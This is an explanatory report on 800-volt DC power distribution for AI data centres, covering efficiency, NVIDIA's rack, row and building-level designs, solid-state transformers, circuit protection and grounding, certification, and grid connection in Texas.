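The best measurements are old and were made at a lower voltage. *DC Power for Improved Data Center Efficiency* (Ton, Fortenbery and Tschudi, 2008) describes a 2006 test in California that ran the same programs on servers fed by AC and by 380-volt DC. The DC systems used 5 to 7% less energy than the two AC systems, which were among the most efficient then on sale, before counting any savings on cooling. The table compares the stages, and its last row combines the UPS and power supply figures from Bontigui and colleagues' model with the figure for the 2006 transformer.

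| Power chain | UPS or rectifier | Transformer | Server power supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AC, 2006 (estimated) | 85% | 98% | 73% | 61% |
| Best AC, 2006 (measured) | 90% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| 380 VDC, 2006 (measured) | 92–94% | None | 92% | 85–87% |
| AC, 2026 (modelled) | 97% | 98% | 94% | 89% |

Ton and colleagues also estimated that DC would use 28% less energy than a typical AC system of the time, and this became the better-known figure. But better AC equipment alone could have achieved five sixths of that saving. To deliver 10,000 watts, the typical AC system drew 16,445 watts, the best AC system would have drawn about 12,600, and the DC system drew 11,815.

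Executives at Schneider Electric, which sells AC power equipment, attacked the 28% figure on similar grounds. Mission Critical's *The Battle of the Titans* reports that they blamed poor data on server efficiency, an obsolete UPS in the test, and journalists who had misread a badly written passage. Schneider's own analysis found "virtually the same efficiency" in the best AC and DC systems, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *White paper compares AC vs. DC power distribution for data centers* (2012). Schneider had an interest in that conclusion, but The Green Grid, an industry consortium, reached a similar one. Its *Quantitative Analysis of Power Distribution Configurations for Data Centers* compared eight simplified designs and found the best AC and DC systems within 1 to 2% of each other.

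AC equipment has improved since 2006, and according to the table, a modern AC chain is more efficient than the DC systems of that year. DC converters have improved too, so this doesn't settle the comparison at 800 volts, and no similar side-by-side test at that voltage appears to be public. *Comparative Analysis of 400 V AC and Bipolar 800 V DC Power*, a master's thesis by Rahmatijami Mahmoudabadi at the Polytechnic University of Milan, used a year of operating data from a large data centre to calculate that DC would reduce both copper use and losses. The thesis compared a real AC system with a hypothetical DC one.

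### Why 380-volt data centres stayed rare

Telephone exchanges have long run on 48-volt DC, but distributing power at that voltage across a large data centre takes too much copper. Engineers therefore tried 380 volts. Mission Critical's *The Time Has Come for 380 Vdc* traces the idea to work between 2004 and 2006 at EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, and Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. Syracuse University opened one of the first well-known installations in 2009. ABB later built a system with a central rectifier fed directly from a 16 kV network. NVIDIA now proposes a similar arrangement at 800 volts.

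Few operators followed. Data Center Knowledge's *Green Grid Enters AC vs. DC Power Debate* reported the consortium's view that 380 volts could give the highest efficiency but would need new UPS products and changes to the power supplies in IT equipment. Connectors and rack power strips also lacked common standards. A data centre owner would have had to persuade server makers to build special models to save a few percent of the electricity, and that saving shrank as AC equipment improved. Bizo (2026), in *New power architectures to reshape data center design*, calls the remaining benefits "arguably marginal" and notes that ABB and Eltek, another equipment maker, sold 380-volt UPS systems with little success. DC data centres are, however, fairly common in China.

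Bizo expects a different result this time because the computers themselves will require 800 VDC. A company that wants NVIDIA's densest racks will have to supply it, whatever the company thinks about efficiency. NVIDIA is also large enough to solve the old problem of persuading suppliers. *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, published by NVIDIA, reports that more than 80 companies are building products to the new specifications, which NVIDIA developed with Google and Microsoft. Bizo expects UPS makers, including Schneider Electric, to offer central 800-volt DC systems.

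Huntington and Tu present 800 VDC as an addition to AC systems. Storage, network equipment and cooling plant will mostly keep using AC for some time. The case for DC is strongest in the densest racks, and the case for extending it to the rest of the building depends much more on the efficiency gains that critics dispute.

### 800 volts or ±400 volts

The large cloud companies began with a different layout. Converge Digest's *Google Pushes 1 MW AI Rack Power Architecture and Liquid Cooling Blueprint* describes Mt Diablo, a design that Google developed with Meta and Microsoft for racks of up to one megawatt. It has one conductor at 400 volts above earth, one at 400 volts below, and a third at the midpoint. Equipment connected across the outer two receives 800 volts, but neither conductor is more than 400 volts from earth.

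This lets makers use parts that the car industry already produces in large numbers. Many electric cars have 400-volt batteries, so capacitors, connectors, fuses and transistors for that level are cheap and well tested. NVIDIA's two-conductor design can use parts from the smaller supply chain for 800-volt cars and equipment made for large solar farms, which often run at even higher voltages.

The ±400-volt layout needs a third conductor, which installers have to route, connect and protect everywhere. If the load is balanced between the two halves, the outer conductors carry the same current as in NVIDIA's design, 1,250 amps for a megawatt. The layout has four wires including earth. With a midpoint as thick as the other wires, the layout carries 200 watts per amp per wire, slightly less than 480-volt AC without a neutral. A thinner midpoint would improve the figure, since the midpoint carries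 little current when the load is balanced.

The two designs partly overlap. The published Mt Diablo specification makes ±400 volts the standard but also permits a single 800-volt supply. Open DC Alliance's *Symmetrical 2-Wire DC Distribution*, from a German-based industry group, recommends keeping the voltages symmetrical about earth without a third power conductor. Huntington and Tu are considering a similar arrangement, with resistors linking the midpoint to earth. Bontigui and colleagues nevertheless found that Google, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA were all working on power racks with different ratings or layouts. Capacity's *800v dc power architecture gains momentum for AI data centres* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry panel considered 800 VDC unavoidable for the largest AI sites but doubted that the industry could introduce it safely and without fragmented standards.

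## How is an 800-volt DC data centre built, and when will it arrive?

In most AI data centres today, the rectifiers that turn AC into DC sit inside the compute racks. NVIDIA's second white paper on 800 VDC, by Huntington and Tu, describes three ways to move the rectifiers further from the chips. Operators can choose whichever suits the building, without adopting the three in order.

| Layout | Where AC becomes DC | Capacity of one unit | Date |
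|---|---|---|---|
| AC baseline | Inside each compute rack | Up to 330 kW (Vera Rubin generation) | In use |
| Option A: power rack | In a cabinet beside the compute racks | About 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Option B: power centre | At the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| Option C: power block | In a container outside the building | About 4.8 MW | First version undated; next generation towards 2029 |

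### From the rack to the edge of the building

In the AC baseline, 480-volt AC runs all the way to the compute racks. Four 100-amp cables run to each rack, and any three can carry the full load. Each three-phase cable can deliver √3 × 480 × 100 watts, or 83 kW. Three can supply 249 kW, a little more than the 190 to 230 kW that a Vera Rubin rack draws.

Option A leaves this AC system in place and adds a power rack, also called a sidecar. Between 12 and 24 AC cables enter the power rack and feed shelves of power supplies, each shelf delivering 110 kW at 800 volts DC. Cables rated at 125 amps, or 100 kW, carry the power to neighbouring compute racks. The building keeps its transformers, UPS and electrical rooms, so this is the quickest way to bring 800-volt DC power into an existing data centre, if the row's AC wiring can carry the load.

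The retrofit is also an extra expense, because the new equipment replaces almost nothing outside the compute rack. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a power rack costs $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as the standard AC equivalent. They estimate that the retrofit adds $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt, which is 8 to 14% of their figure for the cost of a typical site's electrical equipment.

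Floor space becomes a problem as racks get denser. A 660 kW power rack could feed three Vera Rubin racks at 200 kW each, but only one of the later Kyber racks at about 600 kW, so half the cabinets in a row of Kyber racks would hold power equipment. NVIDIA plans denser, liquid-cooled power racks, though Huntington and Tu accept that their density may eventually limit Option A.

Option B takes the power racks out of the row. A power centre at the end of the row converts AC to 800 VDC, which a busway carries above the compute racks. The preferred rating for the busway is 1,250 amps, or one megawatt. Each rack connects through a box on the busway, so Option B needs far fewer cables than Option A. The building's electrical rooms stay as they are, and AC rows can run next to DC rows in the same hall.

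Manufacturers can build a power centre from the same shelves as the power rack, or adapt the rectifiers from large UPS systems. Huntington and Tu describe a group of four 1.6 MW centres in which any three can carry the whole load, so 6.4 MW of equipment delivers 4.8 MW. Schneider Electric and Vertiv are likely to sell central 800-volt UPS systems that would do a similar job. Uptime Institute, a data centre research and certification body, expects these systems by around 2028.

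Option C changes the building, because a power block converts medium-voltage AC to 800 VDC before the power enters the hall. A 4.8 MW block supplies 6,000 amps. Manufacturers would assemble and test the blocks in factories and deliver them in containers, leaving less electrical equipment to install in the building. Batteries could connect directly to the DC side.

Backup is also simpler with DC. Before one AC source can safely take over from another, their voltages must rise and fall together, whereas DC sources only need to have the same voltage. Option C has one spare block for every four working ones, so 24 MW of equipment delivers 19.2 MW. That is 25% more equipment than the load requires, compared with 33% for Option B. NVIDIA treats these five blocks as a standard unit of about 20 MW, so a campus with one gigawatt of GPU racks would need about 50 units.

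### Transformer rectifier units

A power block can use either of two technologies. The first is a transformer rectifier unit (TRU), in which a conventional transformer, working at the grid's frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, lowers the medium-voltage supply to a few hundred volts, and a rectifier then converts it to DC.

The simplest rectifier consists of diodes, which let current through in only one direction. With a three-phase supply, six diodes connect the positive output to whichever phase has the highest voltage at that moment, and the negative output to the lowest. The resulting DC voltage peaks six times in every AC cycle and falls to 87% of its maximum between peaks.

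The "Panama" design, one of the TRU types NVIDIA is considering, uses its transformer to smooth the DC output. The transformer's output windings produce voltages slightly staggered in time, and each set of windings has its own rectifier. With two sets 30 degrees apart, the combined output has twelve bumps per cycle and never falls below about 97% of its peak. Other TRUs use transistors to regulate the output more precisely, either by adapting the electronics of a large UPS or by running many rack-style power supplies in parallel.

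TRUs are heavy, but the industry knows how to build and repair them, and they work with the 34.5 kV supply common at the largest American sites. Huntington and Tu consider them "highly practical" for blocks of about 5 MW.

### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer (SST) does the same job with a much smaller transformer. The size of a transformer's core depends on the frequency of the current:

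V = 4.44 × f × N × B × A

Here V is the voltage across a winding, f is the frequency, N is the number of turns, B is the peak strength of the magnetic field in the core and A is the core's cross-sectional area. If the frequency rises from 60 Hz to 20,000 Hz and everything else stays the same, the core needs only 1/333 of the area. Real transformers shrink by less, because cores overheat at high frequency unless the magnetic field is weaker, and the insulation doesn't shrink with the core.

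A typical solid-state transformer (SST) first rectifies the incoming AC into DC. Transistors then switch the DC on and off thousands of times a second to make high-frequency AC. A small transformer lowers the voltage of this AC and keeps the chips' side electrically separate from the grid's. A second rectifier then converts the AC to 800 VDC. Because transistors control the process, an SST can respond within milliseconds when the load changes.

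The difficulty is the input voltage. Navitas, a chipmaker, and EPFL, a Swiss university, showed a 250 kW SST in 2026 that converts 3.3 kV AC to 800 VDC, according to Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers*. Its transistors are rated at 3,300 volts or less. For a higher input, engineers connect many converter cells in series so that each handles part of the voltage. If each cell could handle 2 kV, a 13.8 kV three-phase supply, which peaks at about 11 kV per phase, would need at least six cells per phase. A 34.5 kV supply, which peaks at about 28 kV per phase, would need at least 15.

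More cells mean more parts to control and more parts that can fail. The small transformers must also insulate the 800-volt side from the full voltage of the grid, and thicker insulation takes up space and traps heat. Most SSTs on sale accept about 15 kV, so they don't yet suit sites that distribute power at 34.5 kV. An operator could put a conventional transformer in front of the SST, but this would bring back much of the bulk the SST was supposed to remove.

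The first American 800-volt sites will therefore look much more conventional. *How SSTs are Reshaping Data Center Infrastructure*, from Microchip, another chipmaker, describes an initial layout in which one transformer lowers 34.5 kV to a level such as 13.8 kV and a second lowers that to 480 volts. A rectifier and a DC converter then produce 800 VDC. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of SSTs, able to convert 34.5 kV directly, towards 2029, in blocks of 10 MW or more. At least one such SST is in development. Siemens and Reinhausen, a German maker of transformer equipment, said in August that they were working on one for inputs of up to 36 kV.

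Investors are betting that the technology will mature. Three SST start-ups (Heron Power, DG Matrix and Amperesand) raised a combined $280 million in a year, according to Miller (2026). Efficiency alone would hardly justify this investment, because an SST is only half a percentage point more efficient than one large rectifier in Bontigui and colleagues' model. The better arguments for SSTs are that they take up less room, respond faster and don't depend on conventional transformers, which are in short supply.

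### From 800 volts to the chip

The first compute racks to accept 800 VDC still use 54 volts inside. Each conversion shelf in the rack holds six 15 kW converters that lower 800 volts to 54, so a 230 kW rack needs at least three shelves. Converters on the circuit boards then lower the 54 volts in stages to the chip's voltage. The shelves fit NVIDIA's existing rack design, and an operator can order the same rack with AC power supplies instead.

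NVIDIA wants to remove some of these stages. In its October 2025 description of Kyber, 800 VDC runs to each compute board, and one converter beside the GPU lowers it by a ratio of 64 to 1, to about 12 volts. Regulators next to the processor then lower it further. NVIDIA says this single 64-to-1 step is more efficient than several smaller ones and takes up 26% less area. The converter has to be close to the chip because a 1,250-watt GPU draws 1.6 amps at 800 volts but about 100 amps at 12 volts.

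The device is an LLC converter, named after the two inductors (L) and one capacitor (C) in its circuit. Transistors turn the incoming DC into high-frequency AC. The inductors and capacitor make the current and voltage oscillate, so the transistors can switch at moments when little energy is lost. A transformer then lowers the voltage, and a rectifier turns the output back into DC.

Suppliers already have boards for this step. Delta, a Taiwanese maker of power supplies, advertises up to 98.5% efficiency for a board that converts 800 volts to 12. One of the boards in STMicroelectronics' *800 V HVDC for AI data centers* steps the voltage down to 6 volts, with a peak efficiency of 96.5%. Both figures are for the most favourable load, and a GPU's load changes constantly.

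It is doubtful that Kyber will use the 64:1 converter from the start. Bontigui and colleagues, writing seven months after NVIDIA's post, expect Kyber's boards to accept 800 volts but convert it to about 50 volts first, as today's racks do. They consider converting directly to a much lower voltage extremely difficult in such a small space, partly for safety reasons. If they are right, Kyber will remove the 54-volt busbar from the rack but keep an extra conversion on the board.

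### A shared specification and rival power racks

According to NVIDIA, its joint work with Google and Microsoft through the Open Compute Project (OCP) produced a white paper in March 2026 and version 0.3 of a specification for SSTs in July. The version number suggests that the specification is still an early draft. *Tech Titans Outline Their Vision for 800 VDC* (Miller, 2026) explains that the companies want common interfaces and performance requirements, including limits on how much the power may fluctuate, and will leave the design of the equipment to its makers. A manufacturer could then sell the same SST to several customers instead of building a different one for each.

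*Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers* (Patrizio, 2026) points out that Amazon is missing from the group. Amazon's absence matters because it is one of the largest buyers, and because the power racks companies are building now already differ. Most follow or resemble the ±400-volt Mt Diablo design. Bontigui and colleagues give details for the four companies in the table, and *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (ServerNews, 2026) describes Vertiv's rack.

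| Power rack | Output | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 800 V | 660 kW |
| Meta | ±400 V | 600–800 kW |
| Google | ±400 V | 900 kW |
| Amazon | ±400 V | 800 kW |
| Vertiv | Either | 900 kW |

Google reaches 900 kW by fitting more power supplies in space that would otherwise hold batteries and capacitors. Its output cables carry 100 kW each and Meta's carry 50 kW, so the two companies can't simply swap cables even though they share a specification. Microsoft started the Mt Diablo project, but Bontigui and colleagues believe it is progressing more slowly than the others. Vertiv offers both 800-volt and ±400-volt outputs, so buyers can delay choosing between them while the standards are unsettled.

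The SST specification comes early enough to prevent some of this fragmentation, since few companies have installed SSTs in data centres. OCP also has a broader project on DC distribution throughout the building. Converge Digest reports that Eaton and ABB, two of the companies that would supply the equipment, lead that project.

### What companies had installed by December 2026

The best-documented 800-volt installation is at Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, China. Envision, a wind turbine maker that has moved into data centres, announced on 2 November 2026 that the system was in commercial operation. *全球首套一体化800V高压直流系统实现AI数据中心商业化运行* (何, 2026) reports that solid-state transformers (SSTs) convert 10 kV AC directly to 800 VDC, with batteries on the DC side. Envision tested the system with real GPU training jobs. The batteries have to smooth fluctuations lasting seconds and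 provide minutes of backup, while the SSTs and storage respond together within milliseconds.

Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) saw the system at work in September, as they report in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*. It served one 5 MW hall, about 4% of the campus's 120 MW first phase. Their visit is good evidence that the equipment exists and runs, but there is little evidence of how well it performs. According to EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026), Envision has not disclosed how much computing the system supports or any measured savings, and nobody has independently confirmed that it is the first of its kind.

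Accounts of the campus also conflict. Envision gives the planned capacity as 3 GW, but Tan and colleagues put Galaxy at up to 800 MW and say 3 GW is the total for all of Envision's plans in Inner Mongolia. They report that Envision delivered the first phase in August, but EconoTimes cites the Chinese business publication Caixin, which found that contractors were still working on it in late October.

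China had two advantages. Existing SSTs can handle a 10 kV supply, so Envision didn't have to wait for a 34.5 kV version. Chinese operators also have far more experience with DC. China Telecom tested 240-volt DC in 2007, and Alibaba introduced its Panama system in 2018. Tan and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the Chinese data centres built in the past decade run on DC, while about 97% of American data centres still use an AC UPS.

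They say Envision's architecture is still only planned in the United States. NVIDIA's power rack was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, and Bontigui and colleagues expected the first installations in late 2026 or early 2027, led by Google and Meta. No operator appears to have published measurements from a working installation. Elsewhere in Asia, NVIDIA presented a 40 MW Foxconn data centre in Taiwan as one of its 800-volt projects in October 2025. Schneider Electric was still discussing 800 VDC as something to prepare for when it briefed journalists in Japan on 25 November 2026 (クラウド Watch, *将来の800V DC実装に向けてデータセンター業界が今しておくべきこととは*, 2026).

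The timetable depends heavily on Kyber, which NVIDIA plans to produce at full scale in 2027. Kyber racks will arrive before most buildings can supply 800 VDC, so Bontigui and colleagues expect nearly all of them to rely on power racks until 2029, when direct conversion from medium voltage should start to take over. They forecast that spending on power racks will peak at about $11 billion in 2028. At their price of $500,000 per megawatt, that would equip 22 GW in one year, more than the 15.7 GW of IT power at all the sites that Epoch AI tracks today. The forecast leaves little room for delays in Kyber, the power racks or the buildings.

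### AC and DC side by side

NVIDIA intends AC and DC to coexist, with storage, network equipment and cooling staying on AC, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*. Companies that rent out data centre space have another reason to keep AC, because their tenants bring older GPU racks and ordinary servers that run only on AC. Bontigui and colleagues expect these companies to keep their central UPS systems for years.

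Using 800 VDC lets more of a site's grid power reach the chips, but it doesn't increase the power the site can take from the grid. The best 800-volt design in Bontigui and colleagues' model allows 6.6% more computing from the same supply, and adding power racks to a building that keeps its central UPS allows 2% more. Patrizio gives a higher estimate, an 8 to 12% cut in annual energy costs, but even a 12% cut in energy use would allow only 14% more computing. Even with the 6.6% gain, an operator would need 88% more power to double its computing with the same chips.

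## What makes 800-volt DC hard to protect and certify?

When a circuit breaker pulls its contacts apart, current keeps flowing across the gap as an arc, a channel of gas hot enough to conduct electricity. In a 60 Hz AC circuit, the current passes through zero 120 times a second, or about every 8.3 milliseconds. At each zero the arc receives no power and the gas cools. If the gap is wide enough by then, the arc can't restart.

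Direct current never passes through zero by itself, so the breaker has to force it down. In a circuit with inductance L and resistance R, the current I changes according to

L × dI/dt = V(source) − V(arc) − I × R

The current can reach zero only if the arc's voltage exceeds the source's. An 800-volt breaker therefore has to raise the arc's voltage above 800 volts, which it does by driving the arc into a chamber that cools it. The current's own magnetic field helps push the arc there. Small currents have weaker fields, so they can take longer to interrupt than large ones, according to Yang and Tu in *Protections for Data Centers Powered by Direct Current*. Yang works for Siemens, which makes circuit breakers, and Tu works for NVIDIA.

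Capacitors make the problem harder because almost every device on a DC network contains them, and they empty into a short circuit within moments. In one of Siemens's comparisons, the current rose by 200 amps per microsecond, which would add 10,000 amps in 50 microseconds. A rectifier can shut itself off when it detects a fault, but the capacitors on its output discharge anyway.

### Series arcs, parallel arcs and ground faults

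A series arc crosses a gap in a single conductor, such as at a loose connector. The current still passes through the computers, so it stays at or below its normal level and an ordinary breaker doesn't react. Detectors sense either a hot connector or the high-frequency electrical noise from the arc.

Solar farms already use such detectors. *Solid-State Circuit Breakers for DC-Powered Buildings*, a review by Morari, Bellinaso and other university researchers, cites an international solar standard that requires detection within 2.5 seconds or before the arc has released 750 joules. An arc with 30 volts across it would release that much in 2.5 seconds at 10 amps, a typical current for a string of solar panels. The same arc on a 125-amp cable to an AI rack would take 0.2 seconds.

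A parallel arc jumps from the positive conductor to the return conductor and bypasses the load. The current is usually large enough for overcurrent sensors to detect. Differential protection, which compares the current entering a section with the current leaving it, can also detect the fault. Parallel arcs can cause an arc flash, a burst of heat and pressure that can severely burn anyone nearby.

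In a ground fault, current leaks from a conductor to earth, perhaps through a metal cabinet or a person. A residual current monitor detects the leak by comparing the outgoing and returning currents, which differ by the amount that leaked. If neither conductor is earthed, very little current leaks, so an insulation monitor measures the resistance between the conductors and earth instead.

### Fuses, mechanical breakers and solid-state breakers

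A fuse contains a strip of metal that melts when too much current flows. A mechanical breaker separates metal contacts to stop the current. A solid-state breaker carries the current through transistors and switches them off, so no arc forms. A hybrid breaker normally carries the current through metal contacts but diverts it to transistors to interrupt a fault.

| Device | Time to clear a short circuit | Main weakness |
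|---|---|---|
| Fuse | About 1 ms to melt in one simulation, plus arcing time | Works once, and fuses on two conductors may not blow together |
| Mechanical breaker | Up to about 20 ms | Slow |
| Hybrid breaker | 1–3 ms | Too slow for the fastest capacitor discharges |
| Solid-state breaker | Under 0.5 ms | Heat and cost |

Engineers compare these devices by let-through energy, or I²t. For a steady current, this is the square of the current multiplied by the time it flows. Multiplying I²t by a component's resistance gives the heat released in that component.

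If a short circuit draws 10,000 amps and a mechanical breaker takes 20 milliseconds to clear it, the let-through (current squared times time) is 2,000,000 ampere-squared seconds, and a cable joint with a resistance of one milliohm would absorb 2,000 joules. A solid-state breaker acts before the current can climb so high. In Yang and Tu's simulation of a one-megawatt system, the peak stayed below 800 amps. Even if 800 amps flowed for a full half millisecond, the let-through would be 320 ampere-squared seconds and the joint would absorb 0.32 joules, which is 6,250 times less heat. The lower current reduces the heat by a factor of 156 and the shorter time by a factor of 40.

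How quickly a fault is cleared also matters to the neighbouring racks. In the same simulation, Yang and Tu short-circuited one of four loads that shared a supply. With fuses, the capacitors of the three healthy loads discharged into the fault, and the voltage took about 20 milliseconds to recover. With solid-state breakers, the voltage at the healthy loads changed by about one volt.

Slower devices can still work if each load has enough capacitors to ride through a fault, and diodes to stop those capacitors from feeding the fault. Yang and Tu estimate that a one-megawatt load would need about 80 millifarads to keep its voltage within 10% of normal for 10 milliseconds. That is enough only if the voltage starts 10% above normal; starting from 800 volts, the load would need about 164 millifarads. AI racks need some capacitors anyway to smooth their power draw, and Yang and Tu concede that, with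 10 millifarads in place, clearing a fault in less than half a millisecond may bring no further benefit.

Transistors have more resistance than closed metal contacts, so a solid-state breaker gives off heat whenever it carries current. A breaker with one milliohm of resistance would produce 16 watts of heat at 125 amps but 1,560 watts at 1,250 amps. This is why Huntington and Tu expect their planned 1,250-amp breaker to need liquid cooling, whereas air can cool the 125-amp version. Transistors also leak a little current when off, so a solid-state breaker also needs metal contacts to isolate a circuit for maintenance.

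Morari and colleagues agree that solid-state breakers suit data centres but say the main objections are their price and electrical losses. Supply is also uncertain. Van den Berg, writing for a manufacturer of these breakers, says demand for fast DC protection is clear but the best design isn't, because the industry hasn't settled on the surrounding system. NVIDIA expects the first production systems to rely mainly on mechanical breakers. These can take 20 milliseconds to act, so each rack will need either a second power feed or more stored energy.

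### Four ways to connect the system to earth

Huntington and Tu are studying four grounding schemes, which differ in how much current flows when a conductor touches earth.

| Scheme | Normal voltage to earth | Advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resistance midpoint | +400 V and −400 V | Small fault current; detects faults equally well on both conductors | Breakers must open both conductors |
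| High-resistance return | +800 V and about 0 V | Small fault current | May be slow to detect a fault on the return conductor |
| Floating | No fixed value | Almost no current at the first fault | Faults are hard to detect and locate |
| Solid return | +800 V and 0 V | Easy detection; breakers need to open only the positive conductor | Large fault current, so breakers must be fast |

In the two high-resistance schemes, a resistor limits the current that can flow to earth. Draft rules for solar installations from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the main American electrical codes, treat direct current as a shock hazard above 100 volts and 40 milliamps. Limiting a 400-volt fault to 40 milliamps would require a resistance of 10,000 ohms between the midpoint and earth. A much higher resistance would make the fault harder to detect.

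High-resistance and floating systems can keep running after a first ground fault, which is useful during a long training job. But the fault leaves the other conductor at the full 800 volts from earth. If that conductor also develops a ground fault, the two faults create a short circuit, so operators have to find and repair the first one promptly.

Solid grounding makes much greater demands on the equipment. Yang and Tu cite a UL outline for ground-fault protection that offers two ways to protect people. One is to interrupt the fault within about 300 microseconds at 800 volts, which no ground-fault interrupter on the market could do when they wrote in December 2025. The other is to use an earth wire with no more than 23% of the live wire's resistance. If both wires are the same metal, the earth wire needs more than four times the live wire's cross-section, which is hard to fit into a crowded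 rack. Huntington and Tu haven't chosen a scheme, but they describe the midpoint version more favourably than the other high-resistance design.

### A cable that stays dead until it locks

Technicians will come closest to 800 volts at the cable between the busway and the rack. Data centre power cords, which now carry lower voltages, are already a known contributor to outages, fires and shocks, according to UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company. Unplugging a DC cable under load would draw an arc between the separating pins.

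NVIDIA adapted its solution from electric-car chargers. One end of the cable is permanently wired to a box on the busway. The box contains a contactor, an electrically operated switch that stays open unless it receives a signal. The connector sends that signal only after the technician has pushed the plug into the rack and locked it. The contactor then closes and makes the cable live. To unplug the cable, the technician operates a release that opens the contactor before unlocking the plug.

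The cables on the first power racks have a mechanical interlock and one pin shorter than the rest. If the plug works loose, the short pin loses contact first, which shuts off the power before the main pins separate. These measures greatly reduce the risk of an arc when a cable is plugged in or unplugged, but they can't eliminate it. For example, a contactor whose contacts have welded together would leave the cable live.

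NVIDIA plans to restrict access to the busway and everything upstream of it to qualified electricians. An insulation fault there may trigger only an alarm, so that the computers keep running. Closer to the racks, where other staff work, the priority is to cut the power quickly.

### Predicting an arc flash

Before anyone works on live equipment, an engineer estimates how much heat an arc flash could deliver to their skin. The usual limit for unprotected skin is 1.2 calories per square centimetre, roughly the point where a burn begins to blister. For AC, engineers can use an established IEEE method based on extensive tests. Its companion checklist (IEEE, 2025) covers only three-phase AC.

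One common DC method assumes that an arc releases as much power as possible. Brainfiller's *DC Arc Flash Calculations* traces the method to a paper by D. R. Doan and explains that the power peaks when the arc's voltage is half the system's. If a direct short circuit would draw 10,000 amps at 800 volts, the worst arc has 400 volts across it, carries 5,000 amps and releases two megawatts. Spread evenly in all directions, this would deliver 0.38 calories per square centimetre to a worker 45 centimetres away in 20 milliseconds. It would reach the 1.2-calorie limit in 64 milliseconds, or sooner inside a cabinet that directs the heat towards the worker.

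Many engineers consider this method too cautious, according to Yang and Tu. IEEE's *Updates on DC Energy Risk Assessment for Data Centers* (2026), the outline of a panel with engineers from ABB and Eaton, describes a draft guide for estimating DC arc currents and energy, but says that a robust, widely applicable model still needs more test data. The 2027 edition of NFPA's workplace safety standard excludes capacitors from its table of protective clothing for DC work and covers them in a separate article, as Electrical Contractor reports.

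Huntington and Tu want to make arcs less dangerous by limiting the current that rectifiers and batteries can supply. This can backfire with fuses and mechanical breakers, which react slowly to moderate currents. Yang and Tu estimate that these devices may take tens of seconds to clear a fault at three times the normal current. Current limiting works best with solid-state breakers, which can act before an arc has fully formed. Yang and Tu argue that this combination could outperform any AC protection now on sale, but they acknowledge that earlier studies haven't fully examined arcs this brief.

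### What inspectors can approve now

American codes don't prohibit 800 VDC. The 2026 National Electrical Code has separate articles for systems above 1,500 volts DC (Krueger, 2026), and 800 volts is below that threshold. But the code requires suitable equipment, and an inspector must approve the installation before a building can switch on its power.

The power rack of Option A is the easiest to certify. Huntington and Tu say that manufacturers can certify it now under UL 62368-1, a standard for IT equipment, because its 800-volt wiring goes no further than the neighbouring racks. But it puts power equipment among the servers. In *Keep the Gray Space Gray*, jasonagee, an experienced data centre engineer, argues for keeping such equipment behind a fire-rated wall, where only qualified electricians work on it.

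Options B and C make 800 VDC part of the building's own wiring, so they also need approved busways, connectors and breakers. Breakers are the furthest along. UL's *Solid State Circuit Breakers* (2025) turned an earlier outline into a full American standard for devices of up to 1,500 volts DC. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), an international counterpart with the same voltage limit, followed in May. These standards only set out how to qualify a product, so manufacturers still have to build breakers at the right ratings and pass the tests.

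Much of the remaining equipment is further behind. In January, UL Solutions (2026) said that dozens of standards needed updating and that many local codes and inspectors were not ready for the new hazards. It is reviewing the gaps with the Open Compute Project, ABB and Eaton. IEEE's *Summary of Standards Priorities and Recommendations* (2026) put DC distribution in the last of three priority tiers, behind rules for connecting data centres to the grid.

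Certified parts don't guarantee an approved system. Leber (2026), of the certification company CSA Group, warns that nobody is clearly responsible for the risks of connecting equipment from several makers, which can arise from how their breakers respond to the same fault. Even a small wiring change on site can void a certificate. Where certification isn't feasible, an inspector may accept a field evaluation, in which specialists assess the equipment where it is installed. CSA and UL Solutions both sell such services, so they have a reason to stress the difficulties, but NVIDIA also says that certifying equipment is not enough on its own.

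The most serious gap for large installations may be the treatment of current limiting. Until regulators accept both the current-limiting devices and the method for calculating their effect, designers may have to assume higher fault currents than the system can produce, and so use stronger breakers and more protective measures than necessary. Leber says compliance problems often surface just before a site switches on, when changes are most disruptive. On a campus built from dozens of identical power blocks, one such problem could delay them all.

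## Why does a grid connection take years?

A large data centre can't draw power from the transmission grid until the local utility and the regional grid operator have checked that the lines can carry the extra load and built whatever is missing. Engineers use the term interconnection for this process, from application to the day the power comes on.

The best-known figures on grid connection delays are for power plants, which wait in a separate queue from data centres. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. No equivalent national figure appears to exist for data centres, so the evidence on their waits comes from individual regions.

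### The path of a 500 MW request

Texas is a useful example of how a connection request proceeds because the state's grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its procedures and deadlines. ERCOT counts any customer of 75 MW or more as a large load. It used to study these customers one at a time, but now studies them in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes the new process, which the state's Public Utility Commission approved on 18 June 2026. The table follows a 500 MW data centre in Batch Zero.

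| Step | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer applies through the local utility | Batch Zero closed in July 2026; the next batch opens in summer 2027 |
| Load study | ERCOT, with data from the utility and developer | Results due in April 2027 |
| Network upgrades | ERCOT plans them; state regulators approve major new lines | Plan due in autumn 2027 |
| Contract | The developer and the utility | Before or after the study, depending on the project |
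| Equipment orders | The utility and the developer, each for its own side | At least 18 months for the slowest items |
| Construction | The utility and its contractors | Power available in stages from 2028 to 2032 |
| Energisation | ERCOT | Final stability study begins five to eight months earlier |

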